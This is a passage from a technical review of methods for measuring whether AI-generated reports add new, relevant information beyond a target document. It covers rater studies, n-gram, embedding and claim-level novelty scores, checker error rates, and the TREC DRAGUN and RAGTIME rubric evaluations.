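Removing roughly the weakest quarter of the workers more than doubled agreement. Part of that gain was automatic, because the software estimated competence from the workers' own answers, so people who often disagreed with others were more likely to be removed. The three experts, all members of the research team, did no better than chance on the hard pairs. They chose the neutral answer more often than the crowd did, which suggests that some of the responses were too similar to rank.

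Raters agreed more when they compared pairs of responses than when they rated single responses. However, a rater can prefer one of two summaries even if neither adds anything to the article. Comparisons can therefore rank systems, but the evaluator needs labels for individual outputs to find out how often a system fails.

The study does not show whether experts are better than crowd workers at recognising restatement. Experts may do better on technical documents, where a layperson could mistake a reworded finding for a new one. For a news article about buses, careful crowd workers with the article open might do as well. An evaluator could test this by giving both groups the same claims, including some that the document implies but does not state.

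### Fluency, length and prior knowledge

A well-written summary can seem more informative than it is. Singh and colleagues caution that the "helpful" label on Community Notes can reflect a fluent style more than usefulness. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* cites a finding by Hosking and colleagues that people who give a single overall judgement tend to undervalue factual accuracy and consistency. In the crowdsourcing study, workers found GPT-4o's responses easier to follow than human ones, although a standard readability formula placed GPT-4o's text at college level or above and the human text at high-school level. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so the workers may have responded to better organisation. Ease of reading doesn't show whether the content is new. Showing raters a plain list of claims removes much of the influence of style.

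When raters give a whole output one label, its length can affect that label even if they make no mistakes. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being new, independently of the others. An output with five claims would have a 41% chance of containing at least one new claim, and an output with twenty claims would have an 88% chance. The longer output would usually pass a test for "anything new", even though on average 90% of its claims would be restatement. Counting the new and restated claims would show how much of the output is restatement. No one appears to have measured whether length also biases raters' impressions in enrichment tasks.

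Raters' own knowledge can also distort the labels, for example if a bus enthusiast dismisses Volder's recall as old news, and so can information they look up themselves. In another part of Schlichtkrull's study, participants answered questions using two conflicting sources, sometimes with a background check. The checks made it easier to decide which source to trust, with an average difficulty of 1.95 out of 5 compared with 2.88 without one. Participants said they had enough information 78.2% of the time with a check and 70.9% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants without a check had looked up similar information online and then reported that they had been given enough, so the question about sufficiency partly measured their own research.

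## Automatic scores for restated and new content

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so developers comparing many versions of a system want scores that software can compute. Some scores compare an output's words with those of the target document, and others compare embeddings or atomic claims. Word and embedding scores take little compute, but they only measure how much an output differs from the target, so they can count irrelevant or invented text as new information. Claim-level scores can distinguish such text from useful additions, but each extra step in computing them introduces errors.

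### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of $n$ neighbouring words. If $G_n(y)$ is the set of n-grams in the output $y$, and $G_n(T)$ is the set in the target document $T$, the share of new n-grams is

$$N_n=\frac{|G_n(y)\setminus G_n(T)|}{|G_n(y)|}$$

Long and colleagues measured copying with two related measures, coverage (κ) and density (δ). Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) introduced both in *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million news articles with summaries. Coverage is the share of an output's words that belong to a run of words shared with the target. Density is the average length of the shared run each word belongs to, counting zero for words outside any run.

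Suppose the whole Eastmere article were "The council voted 7 to 4 to buy twelve electric buses from Volder for £9 million." The table shows the scores for five possible outputs, with capitals and punctuation ignored.

| Output | Content | New trigrams (n = 3) | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council voted 7 to 4 to buy twelve electric buses." | Restated | 0% | 1.00 | 11.0 |
| "Councillors approved purchasing a dozen vehicles, with seven members in favour and four opposed." | Restated | 100% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
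| The article's sentence with £19 million as the price | New price | 14% | 0.94 | 12.3 |
| "Volder recalled an earlier model over battery faults." | New and relevant | 100% | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| "A toaster maker recalled one thousand appliances yesterday." | New but irrelevant | 100% | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The reworded vote looks entirely new and the changed price like a copy. Volder's recall has slightly higher coverage than the toaster story because the company's name also appears in the article. A developer who tuned a system for low coverage would therefore favor off-topic text.

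Coverage alone can also make a new claim look like a copy. Every word of "Volder voted to buy the council" appears in the article, so its coverage is 1.0, but its density is only 1.7. Grusky and colleagues introduced density because rearranging an article's words can convey ideas that the article lacks.

Rewording can look like a large amount of new content, even in real summaries. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) measured this in XSum, where each summary is the introductory sentence of a BBC article. In these summaries, 39% of the single words and 96% of the trigrams don't appear in the rest of the article. Some summaries may contain a detail found nowhere else in the article, but 96% new trigrams doesn't mean 96% new information. New wording can also contain invented details, since summaries that copy less tend to be less faithful.

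The score also depends on $n$ and the denominator. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) uses the smallest $n$ for which a phrase has at least one new n-gram, and treats phrases with at least 15% new n-grams as candidates for human annotation. The sentence with the changed price has one new word out of sixteen, or 6%, so it would not qualify.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) instead measures novelty as 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different n-grams two texts share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two texts combined. This overstates novelty when the target is much longer than the output. A 50-word passage copied exactly from an 800-word article has 48 trigrams, compared with 798 in the article, so its novelty would be about 1 − 48/798, or 0.94. The same paper also tested perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is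 according to a language model given the input, and found little or no correlation with human judgements of novelty.

Comparing only names, numbers and quotations avoids some of these problems, since a rewrite usually keeps them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) scores a news report by the share of its named entities and quoted passages that an earlier report lacks, and treats a score below 0.4 as a sign of copying. But two reports can name the same people and contradict each other, for example on whether a minister confirmed or denied something. The sentence about Volder's recall would also count as a copy, with a score of 0, because its only name is already in the article.

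### Comparing embeddings

Embedding scores catch rewording because sentences with similar meanings usually have similar vectors. If $e(c)$ is the embedding of an output sentence and $e(t_j)$ is the embedding of a sentence in the target, a simple novelty score is

$$1-\max_j \cos\big(e(c),e(t_j)\big)$$

The reworded vote will probably get a low score because it is close to the original sentence. The changed price will probably get a low score too, which would be a mistake.

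*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well embeddings handle numbers. Each of 1,000 questions had two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For example, one question asked who owned more than 15% of a company, and the answers gave an investor a 20% stake or a 5% stake. The correct answer's embedding should have been closer to the question's embedding. Across 13 models and 18 ways of writing numbers, it was closer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

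This test requires comparing sizes, so a model could fail it even if its embeddings of the two answers were far apart. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared numbers directly and found that, for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on their spelling than on their values. The spelling of 9 is closer to 19, which adds one digit, than to 10. With an embedding score, a price rise from £9 million to £19 million could therefore count as a smaller change than a rise to £10 million.

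New facts on the same topic cause a different problem, because the evaluator must choose how similar two claims have to be before the later one counts as old. *NovAScore*, a novelty measure for news articles, includes an embedding version that sets this cut-off at a cosine similarity of 0.6. The paper describes 0.6 as suitable for finding claims that share themes but are not duplicates, and uses 0.85 for almost identical claims. Volder's recall could count as old at 0.6 because the article is about Volder's buses, while more rewordings of the vote would count as new at 0.85.

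### Scoring claim by claim

Claim-level scoring automates the three tests for a claim, but software first has to turn the output into claims that it can test separately.

A language model splits the output into atomic claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system that does this for fact-checking. Claimify first removes anything that can't be verified, such as an opinion. It then uses the surrounding text to resolve ambiguous wording, and drops the whole sentence if the meaning is still unclear. In an enrichment task, an ambiguous sentence still takes up the reader's time, so the evaluator should report how many sentences Claimify dropped.

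Each claim must be understandable alone, so pronouns and other references have to become names. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a sentence about Albert Einstein yields the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and software then replaces "He" with his name. *MaxIM* (2026), a system for incremental summarisation, prompts for complete sentences that each express one fact, with explicit nouns and nothing left out. Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, so readers can see what the original sentence did not state.

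Adding too much context to a claim can make a later check give the wrong result. The software should rewrite "It recalled an earlier model" as "Volder recalled an earlier model". If it instead wrote "Volder, which sold Eastmere twelve buses, recalled an earlier model", the retrieved report would support the recall but not the sale, and a check against the retrieved passages alone would reject a correct addition.

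*Comparing the claim with the target.* An entailment model or an LLM judge classifies the claim as entailed by the target document, contradicted by it, or neither. Only an entailed claim counts as restatement. A claim that contradicts the target, such as one giving a price of £19 million, goes on to the next check, because a source may support it.

The software repeats the entailment test with the retrieved passages in place of the target document. Any claim that neither the target nor a passage supports is a hallucination.

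An LLM judges whether the remaining claims are relevant, given a description of what the reader wants to know. This step may be the least reliable, because people often disagree about usefulness too.

If the output has $n$ atomic claims, of which $n_{\text{res}}$ are restated and $n_{\text{add}}$ pass all the tests for added information, the restatement rate $R$ and the added-information rate $I$ are

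$$R=\frac{n_{\text{res}}}{n}\qquad\qquad I=\frac{n_{\text{add}}}{n}$$

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement rate | 10/10 = 1.0 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Added-information rate | 0/10 = 0 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

The rates for output B add up to 0.7 because two of its claims are irrelevant and one is a hallucination. Evaluators need both rates because cutting restatement from 1.0 to 0.4 would be no improvement if irrelevant facts replaced the restated claims.

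The number of added claims also matters. If output B used four more claims from the article to explain why the recall was important, it would still contain three added claims, but $I$ would fall from 0.3 to 3/14, or 0.21.

### NovAScore and later systems

*NovAScore* was an early system that scored novelty claim by claim. It compares a news article with earlier articles, whose claims it stores in a searchable bank. GPT-4o extracts the new article's claims, and the software finds up to five stored claims that resemble each one, with a cosine of at least 0.6. The paper tests three ways of deciding whether the new claim is old:

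- The embedding version counts the claim as old if the search finds any stored claim.
- The entailment version joins the stored claims into one text and asks GPT-4o whether that text entails the new claim.
- The question-answering version has GPT-4o write three questions that the new claim answers. GPT-4o then tries to answer them from the stored claims, and the new claim is old if the combined answer closely matches it.

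The final score gives more weight to important claims. Let $N_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ is new and 0 if it is old, and let $S_i$ be 1 if a summary of the article mentions the claim and 0 if it does not. For $n$ claims,

$$\text{NovAScore}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_i\big[S_i+w(1-S_i)\big]$$

$$w=\min\big(1,\ \alpha(p-\beta)^3+\gamma\big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of claims that the summary mentions, and the other letters are settings. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, an unimportant claim counts 0.7 times as much as an important one when $p$ is 0.5, and less when $p$ is lower.

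If a summary of output B mentions its three useful additions and two of the claims from the article, then $p$ is 0.5, $w$ is 0.7, and the score is (3 + 3 × 0.7)/10, or 0.51. Output A scores 0, so the measure separates the two outputs. But part of output B's score comes from the invented refund and the two irrelevant facts about Volder, because the method doesn't check whether new claims are supported or relevant to a reader.

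The paper compares the scores with human judgements on three sets of news articles. The table gives the correlations for the entailment version.

| Articles | Human judgement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from TAP-DLND 1.0 | Whole article new or not | 0.626 |
| 500 from APWSJ | Whole article new or redundant | 0.476 |
| 32 on eight topics | Share of claims that are new | 0.920 |

The third correlation falls to 0.835 when both the human and the automatic scores give extra weight to important claims. The entailment version matched people's labels on 94% of the individual claims in those 32 articles, the question-answering version on 91% and the embedding version on 83%.

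The 0.920 is encouraging for claim-level scoring, but it comes from a small and favourable test. People labelled only the claims that GPT-4o had extracted, so any claim it missed was absent from both scores. Eight of the 32 articles were the first on their topic, so all their claims counted as new because there was nothing earlier to compare them with. This probably made agreement easier. Labels for whole articles are a harder test, partly because annotators can disagree about how much new content makes an article new.

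NovAScore did less well in a later test, reported in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026). The test added a copy of each research paper to the texts it was compared with, which should lower the paper's novelty score. NovAScore fell in 73% of cases when the copy was exact and 49% when it was a paraphrase, while a measure based on the nearest embedding fell in at least 99% of cases for both. Embeddings were better at recognising a whole copied document, although they had done worse on single claims in news articles.

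Other recent work uses parts of the same method. *Multi-Novelty* (2025) treats novelty in language-model output as a question of entailment and detects it with GPT-4o and sentence embeddings. *MaxIM* splits summaries into claims with one model and checks whether the source entails them with another. *GENIE* (2026) measures novelty in more detail than a single overall score, but it compares each response with a population of other responses, so a summary of the Eastmere article could count as novel if every other system had written about something else.

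A similar method by You and Guo checks plain-language summaries by separating simplifications from explanations before verifying them. But no published system appears to compare generated text with the reader's own document and also check whether the text is supported and relevant to that reader.

### Errors in splitting

Both rates divide by the number of claims, which depends on how finely the software splits the text. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that there is no natural point at which to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

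In a comparison of four claim extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, the number of claims checked per method ranged from 7,420 to 27,717. Some of this difference came from omissions. The method with the fewest claims captured only 56% of the verifiable details in a sample of sentences, compared with 87% to 92% for the others. Extraction software can also introduce claims that the answer never made, since the original sentence and its context entailed 89% to 99% of the extracted claims, depending on the method.

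Uneven splitting distorts the rates even if every label is correct. If the software split output B's four restated claims into eight and left the other six unchanged, $R$ would rise from 0.4 to 8/14, or 0.57, and $I$ would fall from 0.3 to 0.21. Evaluators should therefore compare systems only when the same software has split all their outputs.

Splitting a sentence into too few claims can hide new information. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker sometimes accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. A sentence that mixed the council's vote with Volder's recall could then count entirely as restatement.

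Missing context can change a verdict too. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim leaves out the podcast, a fact-checker may find evidence that he opposes regulation of something else and reject the claim. To test this, Metropolitansky and Larson restored as much context as possible to each claim and searched Google for evidence again. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the extraction method.

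Automatic splitting is still useful despite these problems. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 extracted claims against the 15 responses they came from. Only one claim misstated its response, and 13 were impossible to understand on their own. But this check would not reveal whether one fact had been split into several claims, each accurate and clear.

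### Facts that the target only implies

An LLM judge, like a human rater, needs to know how much inference to allow. *MapExplorer* (2024), which checks generated text against a reference, defines three levels of strictness:

| Level | When the reference counts as containing the claim | Effect in the Eastmere example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | It states the claim or clearly paraphrases it | "The decision was not unanimous" could count as new |
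| Moderate | The claim follows from it logically, or supports it | "The decision was not unanimous" counts as restated |
| Loose | They share concepts or themes without contradiction | Volder's recall could count as restated |

The moderate level is closest to the definition of restatement used here, but its second condition is too broad. For example, a report that the council had signed the contract would support the article's account of the purchase but would still contain information new to the reader.

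Many inferences also depend on outside knowledge. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that 9.1% had ambiguous labels and 6.7% had wrong ones. A fifth of the ambiguous examples were ambiguous mainly because they relied on knowledge that the document did not state. For instance, one football article used "United", and the claim used "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. A judge who knew the nickname would accept the claim, but one who didn't might reject it.

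Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved one specialised checker from second to fifth among the nine models compared. A developer relying on the uncorrected results might therefore have chosen the wrong judge. Seo and colleagues also found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 general-purpose models they tested. For an enrichment task, such examples could show the judge which inferences to allow.

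Searching for similar sentences before the entailment test can cause more restated claims to be missed. The claim that each bus cost about £750,000 can be inferred only from the total price and the number of buses together. If these appear in different parts of the article and the search finds only one of them, even a perfect judge would label the claim as new. Giving the judge the whole target document avoids this, and most news articles are short enough to include in full.

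### How wrong verdicts change the rates

Suppose the checker correctly recognises a share $k$ of the claims that are in the target document, and a share $c$ of those that are absent. If the true restatement rate is $R$, the measured rate will on average be

$$R'=kR+(1-c)(1-R)$$

Realistic values for $k$ and $c$ come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a checking system of the same name, tested it and two commercial models on 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The two models each recognised about 89% of the supported claims and 67% of the unsupported ones, averaged over 11 datasets. The company's system, which combines these models with a third, recognised 82% and 77%.

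The table shows what would happen if a checker made errors at these rates when comparing an output with the Eastmere article.

| Output | True restatement rate | Measured by one model | Measured by the combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only new claims | 0 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Output B | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output A | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

With a single model, an output that repeated nothing would appear to be one-third restatement. The gap between outputs A and B would shrink from 0.6 to 0.34. A and B would usually still rank in the same order, but with ten claims, chance could easily hide a smaller difference between two systems.

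The added-information rate depends on the same checker twice, once for the target document and once for the retrieved passages. If the relevance test makes no mistakes and no passage repeats the target document, output B's true additions would contribute 0.3 × 0.67 × 0.89, or 0.18, to the measured rate. Restated and invented claims that wrongly passed both checks would add another 0.04, for a total of 0.22 instead of 0.3. Output A would score 0.04 instead of 0. If the retrieved passages did repeat the target document, they would support any restated claim that the first check missed. Output A's score would then rise to 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.10, so the system would appear to add one claim in ten when it had added none.

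An evaluator who knows $k$ and $c$ can reverse the first calculation:

$$R=\frac{R'-(1-c)}{k+c-1}$$

For output B, this corrects the measured 0.55 to 0.4, apart from rounding. However, the error rates vary greatly between kinds of text. On summaries of full-length news articles, one of the two models recognised 97% of the supported claims but only 37% of the unsupported ones. With those rates, output B's measured restatement rate would be 0.77, and correcting it with the average rates would give 0.78, almost twice the true value. Evaluators therefore need to estimate $k$ and $c$ from a human-labelled sample of their own outputs.

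Hobbs and Hinson's figures may exaggerate the problem for enrichment tasks. In the news summaries, most of the unsupported claims that a single model missed had one wrong detail, such as a changed quantity or two sides swapped. Volder's recall should be easier to detect because the article doesn't mention it at all.

Models also make different kinds of mistakes. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), Qwen3 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 33.7% of the scientific claims labelled as supported. Mistral accepted 179 claims for which the evidence was insufficient, compared with 35 for Qwen3. Some of Qwen3's "Not Enough Evidence" answers may have been justified, because the models saw only five retrieved sentences. Still, a judge like Qwen3 would tend to report less restatement than a judge like Mistral for the same outputs.

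Using two automatic checkers and having people check the claims they disagree on could reduce these errors. In the same study, a language model and a smaller entailment model were right on 78% to 91% of the claims they agreed on. But they agreed on only 31% to 38% of all claims, so people would have had to check most claims.

### Padding with trivial facts

A system can also raise its score with facts that are true and new but worthless. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed this for factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a knowledge source supports. A biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. Models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could exceed 80% without providing substantial knowledge.

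The added-information rate excludes facts that the target document implies, but it can still count trivial ones. If output A also included ten minor facts from Volder's website, such as its office hours, and a lenient judge marked them all as relevant, output A's added-information rate would rise from 0 to 0.5, above output B's.

CORE, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, selects which claims should count before the software verifies them. Each claim $c_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the method selects it and 0 if it does not. The method chooses the set with the greatest total weight:

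$$\max\sum_i w_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i+x_j\le 1 \text{ if either claim entails the other}$$

The condition stops a text from getting credit twice for the same fact. Another condition limits how many of the selected claims may misstate the text they came from.

The weight measures how surprising a claim is, given a set $H$ of statements that are true of almost any subject of the same kind, such as "this person breathes":

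$$w_i=\min_{h\in H}\big[-\log P(c_i\mid h)\big]$$

A claim that follows from one of these statements has a probability of 1 and a weight of 0. An evaluator could use this for an enrichment task by adding the target document's claims to $H$. A claim that restated any one of them would then also have a weight of 0. Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

Surprise is still a poor measure of relevance. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim about Volder's recall and 0.01 to the claim that its headquarters are in a former mill. The weights are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, 2.3 and 4.6, so the mill claim counts twice as much as the recall claim. CORE can multiply each weight by 1 or 0 depending on whether a judge considers the claim relevant. This would remove the mill claim, but only if the judge knows what the reader needs.

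## Scoring reports by the outside facts a reader needs

The scores described so far measure how much of the target document the output repeats. An evaluator can instead start from what the document leaves out. People research what the document's reader should know, write a rubric (a list of questions with expected answers), and check which answers the output supplies. If none of those answers is in the document, a system gains nothing by restating it. The most developed example is TREC's DRAGUN track, in which systems write background reports for readers of news articles.

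### The 2024 track on lateral reading

DRAGUN grew out of research on professional fact-checkers, who tend to leave a web page quickly to look up its publisher, its sources and other coverage. Researchers call this habit lateral reading. *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke) describes a first attempt to automate parts of lateral reading.

For each of 50 news articles, systems in that track wrote ten questions that a reader should investigate. Assessors graded the questions by how much an answer would help someone judge the article. The best system scored 0.735, where 1 would mean that all ten questions got the top grade. In a second task, systems searched 87 million web pages for answers to such questions. The best system scored 0.700 on nDCG@10, compared with 0.511 for a simple keyword search.

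The organisers concluded that finding documents was not the main difficulty. But they had left out 42 of the 300 questions, including any with fewer than three useful documents, so the result may not hold for facts that appear on few pages.

Grading questions one by one also does not show whether a list covers what a human investigator would want to know. Zhang (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness*, used Jaccard similarity to measure how much the wording of question lists overlapped. The average was 0.165 between two people, 0.169 between a person and a model, and 0.210 between two models. On this rough measure, the models differed from people no more than people differed from each other. Because the people's lists overlapped so little, a rubric written by one person would partly reflect that person's interests.

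### How assessors built the DRAGUN rubrics

In *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke replaced the search task with report writing. They chose 30 articles from 28 news outlets, most about controversial issues of 2019 to 2021. For each article, a system had up to 250 words to answer the question "What should I know about this article to better assess its trustworthiness?" Each sentence could cite up to three passages from a collection of 114 million, drawn from 11 million web documents.

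Three assessors researched each article independently on the open web, sometimes for several hours. The guidelines told them to look into the publisher, the author, the main claims and the wider context. Each assessor wrote questions with short answers and gave a source for every answer. One of the three then merged the lists into a rubric of at most ten questions and gave each question a weight:

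| Label | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Have to know | 4 | The answer is essential and might change the reader's view of the article |
| Good to know | 2 | The answer would make the reader more confident in their judgement |
| Nice to know | 1 | The answer is helpful background |

The 30 rubrics contain 236 questions and 551 answers.

Zhang explains that the organisers decided against having assessors build the rubrics from the submitted reports, which would have been easier, because the rubrics would then omit any fact that every system missed. For the same reason, they did not limit the research to the collection that systems had to cite. The drawback is that some rubric answers may not be in that collection.

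### The supportive and contradictory scores

An assessor compares a report with each rubric answer and chooses one of four labels. "Supports" means the report gives the key elements of the answer, in any wording, and "partial" means it gives some of them. If the report both supports and contradicts the answer, the assessor chooses "contradicts". "None" means the report is unrelated to the answer.

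If question $q$ has weight $w_q$ and $n_q$ answers, the supportive score is

$$S=\frac{1}{\sum_q w_q}\sum_q\frac{w_q}{n_q}\sum_{a} v_a$$

where the last sum runs over the answers to question $q$. The value $v_a$ is 1 for "supports", 0.5 for "partial" and 0 for the other labels. The contradictory score uses the same formula, but $v_a$ is 1 for "contradicts" and 0 otherwise. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

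One target article, from the technology site The Verge, reports that Epic Games is suing Apple. Its rubric includes the question "What is The Verge?", which has a weight of 4 and three answers. The first answer says that The Verge is a technology news website in New York City, owned by Vox Media. The others concern its political leaning and reliability, and its record on fact checks. If a report gives only part of the first answer and nothing from the others, it earns

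$$\frac{0.5}{3}\times 4=0.67$$

of the question's 4 points. The assessor adds up the points for all the questions and divides by the total available.

### Few contradictions and many omissions

Eight teams, including the organisers, submitted 28 runs, each with a report on every article. The table shows the average scores for some of the runs.

| Run | Supportive | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' system with GPT-4.1 | 0.230 | 0.013 |
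| Best run from another team | 0.218 | 0.005 |
| Run with the most contradictions | 0.166 | 0.025 |
| Organisers' system with gpt-oss-120b | 0.150 | 0.018 |
| Each of five runs from a team whose systems often printed the prompt | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The differences among the top four runs were not statistically significant. Across all 28 runs, assessors chose "supports" for 5.0% of the labels, "partial" for 7.8%, "contradicts" for 0.8% and "none" for 86.4%.

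Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main gap is "focus" rather than factuality, because reports rarely contradict the rubric but leave out much of what assessors consider important. A separate task supports the conclusion about focus. Systems wrote ten questions per article, and assessors compared these with the rubric questions. The best system, Perplexity Deep Research, scored 0.354. Gaps in the collection cannot explain this score, because the system searched the live web and did not have to answer the questions.

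The evidence on factuality is weaker. The contradictory score detects errors only about facts in the rubric, so a report could invent a fact on another subject without penalty. The five runs at the bottom of the table had the fewest contradictions, because text copied from the prompt rarely addresses a rubric answer. A plain summary of the article could do well on this score for the same reason.

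The ratio of the contradictory score to the supportive score is more informative. It was about 6% for the best run and about 40% for the prompt-printing runs, although rounding makes the second figure rough. The prompt-printing runs therefore contradicted the rubric far more often relative to how much of it they covered.

### Reasons for the low scores

The best reports scored 0.230, but Zhang and colleagues expected scores well below 1 because the average rubric has 18.4 answers, which leaves fewer than 14 words per answer in a 250-word report. They also point out that assessors used the live web, while the reports had to cite a fixed collection. The score therefore does not mean that the best reports were 23% as good as they could have been. A human fact-checker's score would show what is achievable, but the organisers do not give one.

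Reports can also miss relevant information that is in the collection. In Zhang and colleagues' later analysis, combining the best answers from all the runs gave a higher score than the best single run for the same article. Together, the systems had therefore found more relevant information than any single report included. However, a combined report would usually be too long, so this higher score was not a realistic target.

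Zhang's *An Iterative Multi-agent RAG System for the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track* examines the organisers' own system. A language model first writes five search queries about the article. For each query, the system finds 1,000 passages, re-ranks them and passes the top 20 to the model, which selects up to three. The model then decides whether it has enough evidence to stop searching, for up to five rounds, before it writes the questions and the report.

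This system scored 53% higher on reports with GPT-4.1 than with gpt-oss-120b, although the two versions scored about the same on questions. Zhang suggests that GPT-4.1 was better at combining evidence, but Zhang still sees room to improve retrieval, selection and writing. Some reports also used words to say that the system had found no information about a question, and these statements earned no points.

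Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Trust Reports*, give their system's scores for each of 30 articles. It averaged 0.078, with a high of 0.312 and zeros on nine articles. They explain that the evidence it retrieved often addressed an article's claims only partially, and that they ran out of time to add a planned step for correcting the questions. A zero could come from a report that only restated the article or from one with many new facts that the rubric did not include.

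### What the scores show about restatement

DRAGUN's assessors did not label restatement, so how common it was cannot be determined from the results. The "none" label marks an expected answer as missing from the report but does not record what the report says instead. The table shows how five sentences about the invented Eastmere article would affect the supportive score if the rubric included only the three useful additions in output B.

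| Sentence in the report | Kind of claim | Supportive score |
|---|---|---|
| "The council voted 7 to 4." | Restatement | No change |
| "Volder recalled an earlier model over battery faults." | Added information | Rises |
| "Volder has its headquarters in a former mill." | New but irrelevant | No change |
| "The government will refund half the price." | Hallucination | No change |
| "No information was found about repair costs." | Statement about the search | No change |

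Four kinds of sentence have the same effect. To find out which of them filled the DRAGUN reports, researchers would have to compare the reports' claims with the articles. The organisers have released the reports, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

An example in the assessors' guidelines shows that one sentence can both add information and restate the article. The target article is an opinion piece in which Steve Milloy argues that the media wrongly blamed climate change for Canadian wildfires. The sample report is one 38-word sentence. Its first 17 words say that Milloy is known for rejecting the scientific consensus on climate change, and the last 21 repeat the article's argument.

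The sentence supports one of three answers to a 4-point question about who Milloy is. That earns 1.33 of the sample rubric's 28 points, or a score of 0.048. The score would be the same without the last 21 words. In a full report, such repetition does harm only by taking up space. That harm can be large in 250 words, but the score does not measure it separately.

### Removing answers that the article already gives

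The table above assumes that every rubric answer is new to the reader. But under DRAGUN's guidelines, assessors write down what a reader should know, and they don't have to leave out facts that the article states. For example, one rubric answer for the Epic Games article is that the company's most popular game is Fortnite. The article probably mentions Fortnite, since the game is at the centre of the lawsuit, so a report might earn at least partial credit by repeating what the article says.

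Suppose the rubric for the Eastmere article had these three questions:

| Question | Points | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Have Volder's buses had problems? | 4 | The recall; the loss of range in winter |
| Does anyone behind the deal have ties to Volder? | 4 | The councillor who proposed it used to work there |
| How did the council vote? | 2 | 7 to 4 |

Output A, which only restates the article, would score 2 out of 10, or 0.2. If output B left out the vote, it would score 0.8. Removing the third question would lower output A's score to 0 and raise output B's to 1.

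To adapt a rubric for an enrichment task, an assessor could read only the target document and label each expected answer as if the document were a report. The evaluator would then delete the answers that the document supports, and any question with no answers left. If the document gives only part of an answer, the evaluator could reduce the answer to the missing part. For DRAGUN, this would take 551 labels, compared with the 15,428 that assessors made for the reports.

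When an outside source confirms a claim in the article, the expected answer should mention that source. For example, if the council's minutes also record a vote of 7 to 4, that confirmation is useful to a reader who doubts the article. If the expected answer gave only the tally, a report could earn the points by repeating it from the article.

These changes would stop a system from earning points by restating text, but a low score could still have any of the other causes. An evaluator would also need claim-level rates to find out what the report contained in place of the missing facts.

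### Nuggets in other report evaluations

DRAGUN's rubrics follow a tradition of scoring texts by nuggets, the pieces of information that a good text should contain. In ARGUE, the version by Mayfield and colleagues, each nugget is a question with a list of acceptable answers, each linked to documents in the collection that support it. A report gets credit for a nugget only if it gives an acceptable answer and cites a document that supports it. CRUX also scores reports by the questions they answer, but it takes those questions from human-written summaries.

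ARGUE measures precision over a report's sentences and recall over the nuggets. In the example about two films' box-office records, precision was perfect, but the report covered three of five nuggets, for a recall of 0.6. Three sentences describing the same re-release of *Avatar* in China all counted towards precision, but together they earned credit for only one nugget.

DRAGUN's supportive score does not require the cited passage to support the answer, so a model could earn points for a true statement from memory that no retrieved passage supports. ARGUE prevents this, but it limits the nuggets to what the collection contains, so it cannot identify important facts missing from the collection.

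An evaluator could adapt ARGUE to an enrichment task by putting the whole target document in the request's "Background" field, so that assessors could leave its content out of the nuggets. Restating the document would then not raise recall, but it would not necessarily lower precision either, because ARGUE ignores properly cited sentences that match no nugget.

The RAGTIME track, which Lawrie and colleagues organised at TREC in 2025, applied ARGUE to reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Assessors wrote an average of 16 nugget questions per request. With reports limited to 2,000 characters, the best run covered about 23% of the nuggets.

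That is close to DRAGUN's best score, although RAGTIME's systems had no target document to restate and its nuggets came from documents in the collection. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the tracks used different tasks, weights and citation rules. But since coverage can be this low without a target document, DRAGUN's low scores are not good evidence of restatement.

Lawrie and colleagues also conclude that citation accuracy is close to being solved, while coverage is not. Their automatic scores fit this better than their human ones. In the multilingual task, citations fully supported up to 96% of a run's sentences according to the automatic judge, but at most 64% in the mainly human assessment. (An error left about a third of the human labels missing, and a language model filled them in.)

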